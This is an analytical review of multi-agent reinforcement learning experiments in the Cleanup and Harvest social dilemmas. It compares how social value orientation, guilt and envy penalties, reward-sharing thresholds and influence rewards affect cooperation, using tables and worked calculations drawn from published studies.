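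The penalty term also gives little guidance while nobody has earned any reward, which is how every Cleanup episode starts. The angle is then the arctangent of zero divided by zero, so a program has to substitute a fixed value, and the penalty is the same whatever the agents do. Even after the first apples are eaten, the angle doesn't change while nobody eats, because all smoothed rewards decay by the same factor at each step. For example, an altruist that has eaten nothing reaches its 90° target as soon as one other agent eats a single apple, and it stays there even if the river fills with waste and no more apples grow.

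An altruist still has some reason to keep cleaning, because it also gets the ordinary reward for apples it eats. Its first apple adds 1 to its own smoothed reward, however much the others have. That apple moves the altruist from 90° to 63° if the others' smoothed rewards average 2, but only to 83° if they average 8. Eating therefore lowers an altruist's social reward less when the others' rewards are higher, and cleaning helps to raise those rewards.

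At the other end of the scale, an agent with a 0° target is still affected by the social reward. It loses reward whenever the others have earned something, and it loses most when it has earned nothing itself. Most papers call these agents "selfish", which slightly understates how competitive the formula makes them.

### Populations of thirty

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on HarvestPatch and Cleanup. They ran 100 episodes in parallel and drew five agents from the population for each one, so each agent kept meeting different partners. For each game they trained 12 uniform populations, four at each of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing the targets from normal distributions with five different means and with standard deviations between 5.6° and 11.3°. They trained four populations for each combination of mean and standard deviation.

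They chose the weight for each game by testing uniform populations of 20 pure altruists, then used that weight throughout. If this choice favoured any group, it favoured the uniform altruists.

The table gives the average collective return at the end of training, with standard deviations in brackets, and the equality score:

| Population | HarvestPatch return | Equality | Cleanup return | Equality |
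|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 (101.7) | 0.90 | −9.9 (11.7) | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 (52.4) | 0.97 | 1.1 (2.1) | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1552.7 (248.2) | 0.29 | 563.8 (235.2) | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 (574.6) | 0.90 | −0.1 (5.7) | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 (107.1) | 0.94 | 2.0 (2.4) | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 (236.3) | 0.95 | 6.3 (7.1) | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 (121.5) | 0.91 | 318.5 (335.0) | 0.64 |
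| Mixed, mean 75° | 1167.9 (232.6) | 0.76 | 1938.5 (560.6) | 0.87 |

(In Cleanup, the equality scores mean little for populations with a mean below 60°, because their total earnings were close to zero.)

The best results in each game support the role explanation. Uniform altruists did best in HarvestPatch, but in Cleanup the mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists. We would expect this reversal from the two invented games.

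These returns seem to be totals for all 30 agents rather than for a group of five. In HarvestPatch, the average return across the mixed rows is 801, or about 27 per agent if divided by 30, which is close to the median of 27.8 per agent that McKee and colleagues report for the same populations. The Cleanup figures are also close (15 and 14.4). If so, a group of five collected about 259 apples in HarvestPatch with uniform altruists, and about 323 in Cleanup with mixed agents averaging 75°.

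### How identical altruists end up in different roles

Groups made up entirely of altruists earned a lot in total, but a few agents received most of it. McKee and colleagues attribute this to a conflict in the agents' shared preference, since every agent wants the others to have the reward but some agent has to take it. Most agents therefore did work that benefited others, while a smaller number specialised in eating, even though this went against their own altruistic targets.

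If some agents split all the reward equally and the rest got nothing, the equality score would be the share of agents that got something. A score of 0.29 in HarvestPatch would then mean that about 9 of 30 agents got a reward, and 0.41 in Cleanup would mean about 12. The real distributions were less clear-cut, but the medians also point to strong inequality. The median return for all uniform populations in HarvestPatch was 15.8. If the median agent in the 0° and 45° populations earned about the average, as their high equality suggests, the median altruist got roughly 6 apples, compared with a mean of 52 for altruists.

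The formula may explain why such a split would persist once it had started. Suppose one altruist has a smoothed reward of 10 and the other four have none. That altruist's angle is 0°, as far from its target as possible. As long as the others eat nothing, its angle stays at 0° whether it eats or not, so each further apple gives it a reward of 1 without increasing its penalty. The other four are on target, since each has nothing while the other agents average 2.5. If one of them eats an apple, its angle drops to 68° and it incurs a penalty. A small accidental lead early in training could therefore turn into a fixed role.

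This argument does not depend on the river, and the split was more extreme in HarvestPatch, where all agents were supposed to be able to follow the same rule. This weakens the contrast between the games. Patches last longer when only a few agents in a group eat, as in the runs that Jaques and colleagues discarded. Part of the altruists' high return in HarvestPatch may therefore come from having fewer harvesters, rather than from a rule of restraint among those that ate.

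Altruistic agents can also take too little. Guo and colleagues trained groups of seven with the same SVO formula and found that agents with a 90° target sometimes left apples for others, who didn't take them. In the open version of Harvest, these groups had about 38 apples left on the map and collected only about 255. Groups trained on a common reward had about 24 left and collected about 420.

### What agents in the mixed populations did

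McKee and colleagues then studied one high-performing mixed population in each game, where the agents' target angles had a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. They recorded 100 episodes and used regressions to relate each agent's target angle to its behaviour.

In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets ate fewer endangered apples (p = 0.006). The researchers measured this with an abstention score, which is 1 if an agent ate no endangered apples or ate them only on the final step, when it no longer mattered. Agents with higher targets also stayed farther from others (p = 0.016). Several agents in one patch can exhaust it quickly, so spreading out protects the apples even if no agent is counting them.

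In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more waste (p = 0.001). They were also more likely to leave for the river while they could still see apples in the orchard, which McKee and colleagues call "behavioral preparedness". The effect remained after the researchers controlled for how often each agent went to the river. Leaving early benefits the whole group, because groups that wait until the orchard is bare lose the apples that would have grown while they were cleaning.

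Preparedness suggests a more flexible version of the role explanation, in which mixed targets would determine who cleans without making any agent a permanent cleaner. If agents differ in how many apples they are willing to leave behind, they leave for the river at different times. The most altruistic agent in the group goes first, and the others can keep eating if one cleaner is enough. Since each episode brings a new group of five, the same agent might go first in one episode and stay in the orchard in the next.

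This version better fits McKee and colleagues' own account of their results. They regard rigid specialisation as a training failure in uniform populations, and they credit mixed populations with more general policies. The best Cleanup populations had an equality score of 0.87. If some agents had only cleaned and got no apples, while the rest shared the apples equally, a score that high would allow at most four cleaners among the 30 agents, or fewer than one per group of five. Most agents must have eaten a fair number of apples, so any that did much cleaning must have done both jobs.

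The differences in cleaning were also moderate. For each extra degree in its target, an agent cleaned 1.68 more units of waste per episode. An agent one standard deviation above the mean would clean about 25 units more than an agent one standard deviation below it. If a unit is one cell and waste built up as fast as in the 2018 game (about 500 cells per episode), each of the five agents would have to clear about 100 on average. A gap of 25 is too small to divide the agents into cleaners and eaters.

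### Does the mixture itself matter?

Despite the reversal in the table, the 2020 experiments don't establish that mixing the targets helped in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations differ from the uniform altruists in both the mean and the spread of their targets, and either difference could explain any advantage.

The lower mean might help even without mixing, because a uniform population at 75° might clean the river and share the apples without splitting into rigid roles. A 90° target rules out eating any apples, while a 75° target allows an agent about 27% of what the others have on average. Five agents with a 75° target still face a conflict, because they can't all have less than the others. But an equal division would put each only 30° off target instead of 45°, and an agent would have less reason to refuse apples altogether.

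At a mean of 45°, where both kinds of population exist, mixing hardly changed the return in Cleanup, which rose from 1.1 to 6.3, or about five extra apples among 30 agents. In HarvestPatch the return rose from 665.9 to 764.1, but the standard deviation of the mixed populations was more than twice this difference. So mixing didn't lower the return in HarvestPatch, although the orchard game suggests it would.

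The comparison at 45° is somewhat unfair to the role explanation, though, because the populations had hardly any strong altruists to clean the river. Even with the widest spread that McKee and colleagues used, a normal distribution around 45° puts only about 2% of agents above 67.5°, which is fewer than one agent in a population of 30. A better test would compare a uniform 45° population with one in which half the agents have targets near 0° and half near 90°. Both would have the same mean, but the second would contain agents suited to each role.

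If Cleanup needs agents with different motives and Harvest doesn't, a wider spread of motives should matter more in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues instead found clearer evidence that spread mattered in HarvestPatch. There, its effect on the median return depended on the mean (p = 0.030), and widely spread populations had slightly higher medians when the mean was high. The same interaction was not significant in Cleanup (p = 0.30). This result doesn't support the role explanation, but the test could easily have missed an effect in Cleanup because the standard deviations covered only a narrow range and most populations there earned almost nothing.

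Mixed populations had higher median returns than uniform ones overall, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch (p < 0.001) and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup (p = 0.020). But these comparisons pool populations with very different mean angles. In Cleanup, the pooled result depends mostly on the mixed populations with a mean of 75°, which earned about 86% of the mixed populations' total return and have no uniform counterpart.

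Guo and colleagues come closest to filling the gap, because they gave all seven agents the same target and included 67.5° among the angles they tried. In their version of Cleanup, the 67.5° groups earned about 1,060, compared with about 1,411 at 90°. So a population doesn't need mixed targets or full altruism to keep a river clean. But in the 2020 study, mixed populations averaging 75° did much better than uniform altruists. If they did so only because their average target was lower, one might expect the 67.5° groups to show some advantage too. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two studies used different maps, learning algorithms and weights, and the published settings list a single random seed.

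### Later work on mixed targets

The follow-up studies mostly ask whether mixed targets make agents behave differently, rather than whether mixed groups earn more. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents with targets from −15°, which makes others' losses rewarding, to 75° or 90°. They replaced the angle penalty with a weighted sum,

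$$\hat r_i = r_i\cos\theta_i + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta_i,$$

in which the size of the rewards does count, so equal poverty no longer satisfies a 45° agent. They used map-based versions of three classic two-player games and a five-player game about mushrooms, but neither Cleanup nor Harvest.

Chicken, one of the two-player games Madhushani and colleagues studied, comes closest to the role problem in Cleanup. Each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, so one should give way and the other should not. Selfish agents learned to give way some of the time, but did not adjust to their partner. New selfish agents trained against partners with mixed targets did learn to adjust. They tended to give way to uncooperative partners and take advantage of cooperative ones.

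That kind of flexible role-taking would help in Cleanup, but it didn't raise scores in Chicken, which rewards players for taking opposite roles. Scores ran from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best in each test with unfamiliar partners. In Chicken, agents trained against mixed partners averaged 0.696, while agents trained against selfish partners averaged 0.745. In Stag hunt, where both players do best by making the same risky choice, agents trained against mixed partners did slightly better, averaging 0.876 to the others' 0.856.

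A later study of HarvestPatch fits the role explanation somewhat better. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) estimated how often two agents from the same population would choose different actions in the same situation. Mixed SVO targets increased this variation, while identical targets left it about the same as without SVO (p = 0.99). In a separate experiment, raising the population size from one to eight also made behaviour more varied but had no effect on rewards in HarvestPatch. The lack of effect is expected if Harvest doesn't need different roles. The study did not include Cleanup, so it doesn't show whether varied behaviour would have helped there.

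### Roles without different motives

Several experiments since then have produced cleaners and eaters without giving agents different motives. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports that in most pairs of independent learners playing two-agent Cleanup, one agent did most of the cleaning and the other ate almost all the apples. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), four agents were trained on a collective objective, and one took most of the apples while another mainly cleaned. Random differences between learners are apparently enough to determine who does what, at least in small groups.

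In the two-agent experiment, the pairs that earned the most had a reward combining altruism and fairness, and both agents did a substantial share of the cleaning, so specialisation wasn't the best arrangement either. Cleanup requires both cleaning and eating within an episode, but agents can take turns at each. In principle, all agents could follow the same rule, such as "clean when the river is dirty, otherwise eat".

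It can also be hard to distinguish useful roles from free-riding. *OpenSocialJax* includes notes that language-model agents wrote after playing a version of Cleanup in groups of five copies of the same model. In one trial, one agent ate 39 apples without entering the river, while another cleared 49 cells of waste and ate nothing. The paper classifies this as free-riding, but the same figures could describe an efficient division of labour. To tell which it was, one would need to know whether the group as a whole cleaned enough.

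Other researchers have tried to make the worse role worthwhile for the agents that take it. In *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) let each agent learn how much of its reward to give to each of the others, so that eaters can share their reward with cleaners. An agent's role in their method consists of the shares it receives. They report a stable division of labour, but the agents are also rewarded for cooperating and have an extra training objective that makes their behaviour match their role. We therefore can't attribute the improvement to the roles alone.

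How each role is rewarded matters because choosing roles can itself be a social dilemma. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) point out that self-interested agents will leave a necessary but poorly rewarded role to somebody else. The agents in their model learned to fill all the necessary roles once social sanctions shifted reward from antisocial roles to prosocial ones. Without such a transfer, the cleaner loses reward by cleaning. Mohamed and colleagues found that one agent often received almost no reward in the most productive groups in their experiments.

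## Third explanation: dilemmas differ in how much concern for others they demand

An added reward changes an agent's choice only if it outweighs what the agent gives up by cleaning the river or sparing an apple. According to the third explanation, each dilemma has a threshold of concern for others, and selfish play remains the more rewarding choice until the weight on the added reward exceeds that threshold. A reward can therefore work in one game and fail in another because its weight is above the first game's threshold but below the second's. If so, guilt is not especially suited to cleaning, and a weight larger than the 0.05 used in 2018 might have worked in Harvest.

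### The threshold in a game of giving

The threshold is easiest to calculate in a linear public goods game, a standard game in experimental economics. Each of $N$ agents has one unit of reward, which it can keep or put into a common fund. Each agent then receives $m$ for every unit in the fund, including its own. This is a dilemma when $m < 1 < Nm$, because a contributor gets back less than it gave but the group as a whole gets more.

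A benevolent agent adds $w$ times the sum of the others' rewards to its own. Contributing costs it $1-m$ and brings the other agents $(N-1)m$ in total, so it contributes if

$$w > \frac{1-m}{(N-1)\,m}.$$

With five agents and $m = 0.4$, an agent that contributes loses 0.6 and the others gain 1.6 in total, so the threshold is $0.6/1.6 = 0.375$. The threshold does not depend on how many others contribute, so a benevolent agent above it contributes even if no one else does.

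A guilty agent does depend on the others. The fund pays everyone the same amount, so an agent that keeps its unit ends up exactly 1 ahead of each contributor. If $k$ of the others contribute, its guilt penalty is $\beta k/(N-1)$, and it gives up its unit only if

$$\beta\,\frac{k}{N-1} \ge 1-m.$$

When all four others contribute, a guilt weight of 0.6 is enough to keep the fifth agent contributing. The required weight rises to 0.8 when three of the others contribute and to 2.4 when only one does. If nobody else contributes, no guilt weight is large enough.

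This condition is easier to meet than the rule $s > 1/\beta$, which assumes that a cooperator's sacrifice has no effect on what anyone else earns. Here the fund returns part of each contribution to the contributor, so the temptation to withhold ($1-m$) is smaller than the resulting lead over contributors (1). At an effective guilt weight of 0.84, which the 2018 agents would have had if $\lambda$ was 0.95, cooperation is impossible under the older rule, but in this game an agent keeps contributing as long as three of the four others do.

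Envy cannot sustain contributions, however heavily it is weighted, because an agent that contributes falls behind everyone who doesn't. The game also lacks the fining beam through which envy is supposed to protect the apples in Harvest.

### The same payoffs as a game of taking

If every unit instead starts in the fund, an agent can leave its unit there, where it pays 0.4 to each of the five agents, or take it out and keep 1 for itself. If $k$ others leave theirs, the agent earns $0.4(k+1)$ by leaving its unit and $1 + 0.4k$ by taking it. These are the same payoffs as for contributing and keeping in the giving game, so the thresholds are still 0.375 for benevolence and 0.6 for guilt.

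On this threshold view, it should therefore not matter in itself whether a dilemma calls for contribution or restraint, although people do not always treat equivalent giving and taking games alike. A guilt weight that keeps a river clean should also keep patches alive, unless the two games differ in how much a defector gains or how much it harms the others. The first explanation instead predicts that guilt favours cleaning, because cleaning is an action an agent can take to close the gap.

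Group size also matters. If $m$ stays at 0.4 and the group grows from five to ten, the benevolence threshold falls from 0.375 to about 0.17 because each contribution helps more agents. The guilt threshold stays at 0.6. If the fund instead doubles contributions and splits them among everybody, $m$ falls to 0.2 in the larger group, the benevolence threshold rises to 0.44, and the guilt threshold rises to 0.8. A weight that works for five agents may therefore fail for ten, even when the game looks the same.

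### Starting cooperation and completing it

The benevolence threshold is a single number here only because every unit in the fund pays the same. It varies in the two invented five-agent games that illustrated fear (game A) and greed (game B). From their payoffs we can calculate how much weight an agent must put on the others' rewards before it prefers to cooperate:

| Other agents cooperating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
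|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A: weight needed | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Game B: weight needed | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 1.5 |

When the first player in game A cooperates, its payoff drops from 4 to 1, while the payoff of each of the four others rises from 4 to 5. It loses 3 and the others gain 4 in total, so it needs a weight above 0.75. The 1.5 at the end of game B's row is above 1 because the fifth cooperator loses more than the others gain, which lowers the group's total from 52 to 50.

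At a weight of 0.5, agents in game A would maintain universal cooperation but could not reach it from universal defection. In game B, the same weight would lead to four cooperators from any starting point. Any claim about the weight a game needs must therefore specify what the other agents are doing.

### Two ways to define the threshold

Game theorists have defined the threshold in ways that differ on exactly this point. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask what fraction of the group's total payoff one must add to each player's own payoff before a best outcome for the group becomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by switching alone. For the linear public goods game with multiplier $c = Nm$, they find

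$$\frac{1-c/N}{c-1},$$

which is 0.6 in the example. This looks higher than 0.375, but the group total includes the player's own payoff. Adding 0.6 of the total gives a player 1.6 times its own payoff plus 0.6 times everyone else's, and 0.6/1.6 is 0.375. (That the guilt threshold is also 0.6 is a coincidence of these numbers.)

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) suppose that players agree to keep a fraction $s$ of their own rewards and divide the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level $s^*$ is the largest fraction that players can keep while cooperation remains the better choice whatever the others do. For a learner, sharing ranks outcomes in the same way as a benevolent reward with weight $w = (1-s)/((N-1)s)$. In the linear game $s^*$ equals $m$, so each player can keep 40% and give 15% to each of the four others.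 The weight is then 0.15/0.40, which is again 0.375.

The two definitions give different results for Stag hunt. Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level is zero because mutual cooperation is already stable. Willis and colleagues give their version of the game a self-interest level of 2/3 because a player who expects the other to defect still does better by defecting. Similarly, Game A needs no concern for others by the first definition and a weight of 0.75 by the second.

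One result seems to contradict the claim that taking is no harder to resolve than giving. Apt and Schäfer also study a commons in which each user takes a share $x_i$ of a resource and receives $x_i(1-X)$, where $X$ is the total taken. They find that its selfishness level is infinite. The best total is at $X = 1/2$. From there, taking a small extra amount $\varepsilon$ brings a user a gain roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$ but costs the group only $\varepsilon^2$, so users always want to take slightly more. An infinite selfishness level corresponds to $w = 1$, and for smaller weights the equilibrium works out as

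$$X = \frac{N}{N+1+w(N-1)}.$$

Five selfish users get 56% of the best possible total. At a weight of 0.375 they get 89%, and at 0.85 they get more than 99%. The infinite value comes from the curved payoff, since the linear taking game has a finite threshold. In this commons, concern for others improves the outcome gradually, and only the exact optimum requires full concern.

### Measured thresholds in Harvest and Cleanup

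Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated such thresholds by training agents. They used versions of Harvest and Cleanup with seven agents and episodes of 2,000 steps, and ran each experiment with five random seeds. They first trained selfish agents, adding players one at a time, and then had the agents share more and more of their reward. Starting with selfish agents makes the test demanding, because they have to abandon defection they have already learned.

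The results from the selfish stage already fit the idea that the threshold depends on group size. In Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents kept the apples growing in all five runs, while groups of five to seven stripped the map of apples. Willis and colleagues explain that as the group grows, each agent bears a smaller share of the damage from its own overharvesting.

The table gives the mean collective reward in the sharing stage, with standard deviations in brackets. The second column converts the share kept into the weight on each other agent's reward:

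| Share kept | Weight on each other agent | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 208 (231) | not listed |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | not listed | 4,313 (504) |

For each game, the researchers identified the largest share kept that did not give a significantly worse result than the best one. This puts the threshold weight between 0.33 and 0.40 in Harvest and between 0.40 and 0.50 in Cleanup. Cleanup seems to demand slightly more concern for others, but the evidence is weak. The difference depends on the Cleanup result at a weight of 0.40, which had a p-value of 0.06, below the cut-off of 0.1. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, the two games would have had the same estimate.

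Cleanup and Harvest differ more clearly in how the reward changes with the weight. At a weight of 0.33, the Cleanup groups reached 79% of their best result, while the Harvest groups reached only 55%. The large standard deviations in Harvest suggest that some runs had recovered and others had not, which would make sense because an emptied patch there never regrows.

In a recording of one trained Cleanup group, one agent cleaned full time and ate nothing. Sharing gives an agent in this role a reward. If one agent cleaned and the other six earned equal parts of the best total of 4,613, with each agent keeping a quarter of its reward and splitting the rest equally among the others, the cleaner would end up with about 577 and each eater with about 673.

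These measurements imply that a benevolent reward with a weight of at least 0.5 should work in both games, which agrees with the finding that strong altruism raised output in both. They also suggest why moderate altruism helped little in Cleanup. In a weighted-sum version of SVO, a 45° target gives each of six other agents a weight of only 1/6, which is below both ranges.

The threshold view has more trouble explaining the results for guilt. In the linear game, the guilt threshold is $1-m$, which equals $1-s^*$. The measured self-interest levels would then convert to guilt thresholds of 0.67 to 0.71 in Harvest and 0.71 to 0.75 in Cleanup. Guilt should therefore work at least as well in Harvest as in Cleanup, but Hughes and colleagues found the opposite. The conversion is rough, because neither game is linear and the maps, group sizes and learning algorithms differ. Still, if guilt failed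 in Harvest because it was too weak, Harvest should require clearly more concern for others than Cleanup, and the measurements don't show that.

### When more concern makes things worse

Apt and Schäfer prove that if one weight makes a best outcome stable, every larger weight does too, so collective return should rise around the threshold and then stay level. In several experiments with learners, however, it peaked and then declined.

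As a control for their influence reward, Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents on each agent's own reward plus $\eta$ times the sum of the others' rewards. They searched values of $\eta$ from 0 to 2, and 0.85 was best in both games. This is well above both measured thresholds, so it fits the view that a strong enough reward carries over. It is weak evidence about where the thresholds lie, because the search was for the best weight and not the smallest sufficient one. The games may also share the same best value by chance, since the same random search varied other training settings.

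The returns in this control were very unequal. In Cleanup, no group that scored more than 20 points had a positive return for every agent. This inequality can persist because a high weight on others' rewards leaves an agent little incentive to eat apples itself. At a weight of 0.85, an agent gets 0.85 when another agent eats an apple and 1 when it eats the apple itself, a difference of only 0.15. At a weight of 1, it gets the same reward whoever eats the apple.

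Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, tried to correct this by adding up the logarithms of the agents' expected returns. Under this objective, an extra apple counts for four times as much if it goes to an agent expecting 10 than if it goes to one expecting 40. The change also lowers the threshold in two-player dilemmas. Let $R$ be the payoff for mutual cooperation, $T$ the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and $S$ the payoff for cooperating with a defector. When $T > R$, cooperation becomes stable at a weight of

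$$\frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}.$$

With payoffs of 4, 3 and 1 for $T$, $R$ and $S$, the logarithmic threshold is 0.26, while the threshold for a benevolent reward on plain payoffs is $(4-3)/(3-1) = 0.5$. The logarithmic threshold is always lower, because a logarithm gives less weight to the defector's gain and more to the loss of the player left with little.

They then tested the objective on Cleanup with seven agents. At full altruism, where every agent trains on the same group objective, groups using the logarithmic sum collected about 120 apples per episode, while groups using the plain sum collected about 40. Only two of the seven agents in the plain-sum groups learned to harvest. Their groups' Gini coefficient was close to 0.8. It would have been 0.71 if the two had split the apples evenly, so one probably ate considerably more than the other.

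Xu and colleagues varied the weight on the others' logarithmic returns and found that 0.7 gave the best result and full altruism the worst. A weight of 0.2 also lowered the harvest. A second, much noisier learning algorithm did best at 0.5. Training was short in these experiments, with episodes of only 100 steps, so full altruism may just have been slower to learn. The researchers also note that seven agents put little pressure on the apple supply at the regrowth rate used.

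On a common scale, the results for the two games look like this:

| Experiment | Agents | What it measured | Weight on each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues, Harvest | 7 | threshold | 0.33–0.40 |
| Willis and colleagues, Cleanup | 7 | threshold | 0.40–0.50 |
| Jaques and colleagues, both games | 5 | best weight | 0.85 |
| Xu and colleagues, Cleanup | 7 | best weight, logarithmic objective | 0.7 or 0.5 |

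In separate runs of both games, Willis and colleagues also got better results at the self-interest level than with a full team reward. They suggest that an agent that keeps more of its own reward avoids some of the credit assignment and free-riding problems of a shared group reward. The threshold view covers only the defection that increases an agent's reward when its concern for others is too low, not these problems.

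### Cooperation that pays but that learners miss

A threshold specifies when cooperation is stable, or when it is the better choice, but does not guarantee that learners will learn to cooperate. The clearest example is Externality Mushrooms, a third game that Willis and colleagues tested. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2, divided among all five agents. Choosing green over red therefore has the same immediate payoffs as contributing in the linear game with $m = 0.4$, so one would expect a threshold of 0.375.

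The actual threshold is zero, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms raises the number that others will later eat and share with it, so even a selfish agent gets more reward by eating green ones. Yet selfish agents trained directly in the five-player game ate red mushrooms almost exclusively, because the extra reward from eating green ones arrived too many steps later for the learning algorithm to connect it to the choice. Agents that started alone and gained companions one at a time learned to eat more green mushrooms.

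Harvest shows a milder version of the same failure. Seven agents with a full team reward had no conflict of interest left, but together they still collected less than one agent did alone, so all seven would have earned more if six of them had stayed idle.

In Cleanup, weighting the others' rewards, however heavily, has no effect until apples start to grow, and one cleaner may not be enough to make them grow. Willis and colleagues report that under the default settings, pollution builds up faster than a single agent can remove it. For a lone cleaner, $m$ is then effectively zero, and the formula for the linear game gives an infinite threshold. Apt and Schäfer give a small example of the same problem, in which two players get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither gains by switching alone, however much they care about each other.

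Willis and colleagues deliberately avoided this problem. Their Cleanup agents started with a policy that had learned, playing alone, to clean and harvest in a version of the game where pollution stayed low enough for a little cleaning to have an effect. The measured thresholds therefore describe agents that know how to clean and have to decide whether to do it. An agent that starts with random actions, as in most experiments on social rewards, may not learn to clean at any weight because it never sees the benefit.

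The starting point also mattered for agents that already had the skills. When the researchers put the single-player policies straight into groups of seven, with slightly less sharing than the measured threshold, the groups still learned to cooperate, but more slowly. That amount of sharing had not been enough to make agents cooperate once they had learned to act selfishly.

The threshold view could therefore explain guilt's poor result in Harvest, but only if the order in which agents learn also matters. A direct test would take groups that already harvest sustainably, remove whatever reward taught them to, and train them further with guilt weights from 0.05 upwards. If the groups kept harvesting sustainably above some weight, guilt would be able to sustain cooperation in Harvest, and its poor result in 2018 would reflect too small a weight or a bad starting point.

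## Fourth explanation: rewarding influence helps where agents must signal and coordinate

Agents can weigh each other's rewards as heavily as their own and still interfere with each other, as the seven Harvest agents with a full team reward did. The fourth explanation is that part of the difficulty in these games is coordination. Each agent sees only part of the map, and its best action depends on what the others are doing elsewhere. A reward that makes agents respond to each other could therefore raise the group's return even if they give no weight to each other's rewards.

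Jaques and colleagues designed the influence reward, a bonus for changing what others do, with this in mind. Computing it requires knowing how the other agents behave but not their rewards, whereas the inequity penalties and SVO both require every agent's reward.

### How the reward measures influence

Suppose agent $k$ acts first and agent $j$ sees that action before choosing its own. The influence of $k$ on $j$ is then calculated as follows:

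1. Take the probabilities that $j$ gives to its possible actions after seeing what $k$ actually did.
2. Imagine that $k$ had acted differently, and compute $j$'s probabilities for each alternative.
3. Average $j$'s probabilities over all the actions $k$ might have taken, weighting each by how likely $k$ was to take it.
4. Measure how far the probabilities from step 1 are from this average.

Adding up the result over all other agents gives the influence reward:

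$$c_k = \sum_{j\neq k} D\Big(p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{\tilde a_k} p(a_j \mid \tilde a_k, s_j)\,p(\tilde a_k \mid s_j)\Big), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Here $a_k$ is the action that $k$ took, $\tilde a_k$ runs over the imagined actions, and $s_j$ is the situation as $j$ sees it. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows the more they differ. Agent $k$ trains on $w_r r_k + w_c c_k$, a weighted sum of its reward from the game and its influence.

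For example, suppose a scout near the orchard in Cleanup either walks or stands still, and a cleaner at the river either heads for the orchard or keeps cleaning. The scout walks on 20% of steps. The cleaner heads for the orchard with probability 0.9 if the scout walks and 0.1 if it stands still, so on average it does so with probability $0.2\times0.9 + 0.8\times0.1 = 0.26$. When the scout walks, its influence is

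$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.26} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.74} \approx 0.92.$$

The same calculation for standing still gives about 0.08. Walking earns more because it is rarer and moves the cleaner further from its usual behaviour.

Averaged over the scout's two actions, the influence is $0.2\times0.92 + 0.8\times0.08 \approx 0.25$. This average is the *mutual information* between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. The entropy, or uncertainty, of the cleaner's next action is 0.57 for someone who can't see the scout and 0.33 for someone who can, and the difference is again about 0.25.

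Jaques and colleagues prove that the influence reward equals this mutual information in expectation, and expect agents that maximise it to coordinate better. They reward each action separately rather than using the average, so that the agent can more easily learn which of its actions had an effect. They also argue that linking agents' actions should make policy-gradient updates less noisy, which would help in larger groups.

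The scout can't earn influence by walking all the time, because the cleaner's average behaviour would then be the same as its response to walking, and the influence would be zero. The scout has to vary what it does and the cleaner has to respond, but the response doesn't need to be useful. If the cleaner headed for the orchard with probability 0.1 when the scout walked and 0.9 when it stood still, the scout would earn exactly as much.

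### Three versions and their results

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents with three versions of the reward. In the *basic* version, the training program reads the other agents' probabilities directly from their networks. Some agents are influencers, and these act before the rest. Every agent receives information about the others' actions, even when those agents are outside its view.

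In the *communication* version, each agent also sends one symbol per step, which all the others receive on the next step. The symbols have no built-in meaning. The influence reward trains only the part of the network that picks symbols, while the game's reward alone trains the part that moves the agent.

In the *model* version, each agent learns to predict the others' next actions and uses these predictions to estimate its own influence. The agents can therefore train independently, and all of them can be influencers.

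The table gives the final collective reward for each version with its best settings. The brackets contain the gain over selfish agents and the ratio to their score, both calculated from the published figures:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish baseline (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 (+186, 3.1×) | 750 (+265, 1.5×) |
| Influence, basic | 190 (+101, 2.1×) | 1,073 (+588, 2.2×) |
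| Influence, communication | 166 (+77, 1.9×) | 951 (+466, 2.0×) |
| Influence, model of others | 392 (+303, 4.4×) | 588 (+103, 1.2×) |

The best version depends on the game. The model version came first in Cleanup but last of the three in Harvest, where the basic version did best. No single version beat inequity aversion in both games, but the basic and communication versions each roughly doubled the selfish agents' score in both.

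The inequity figures come from earlier experiments by Hughes and colleagues, and Jaques and colleagues don't specify which penalty produced them. If these are the best results for each game, the guilt penalty produced the 275 and the envy penalty produced the 750, so no single penalty achieved both scores either.

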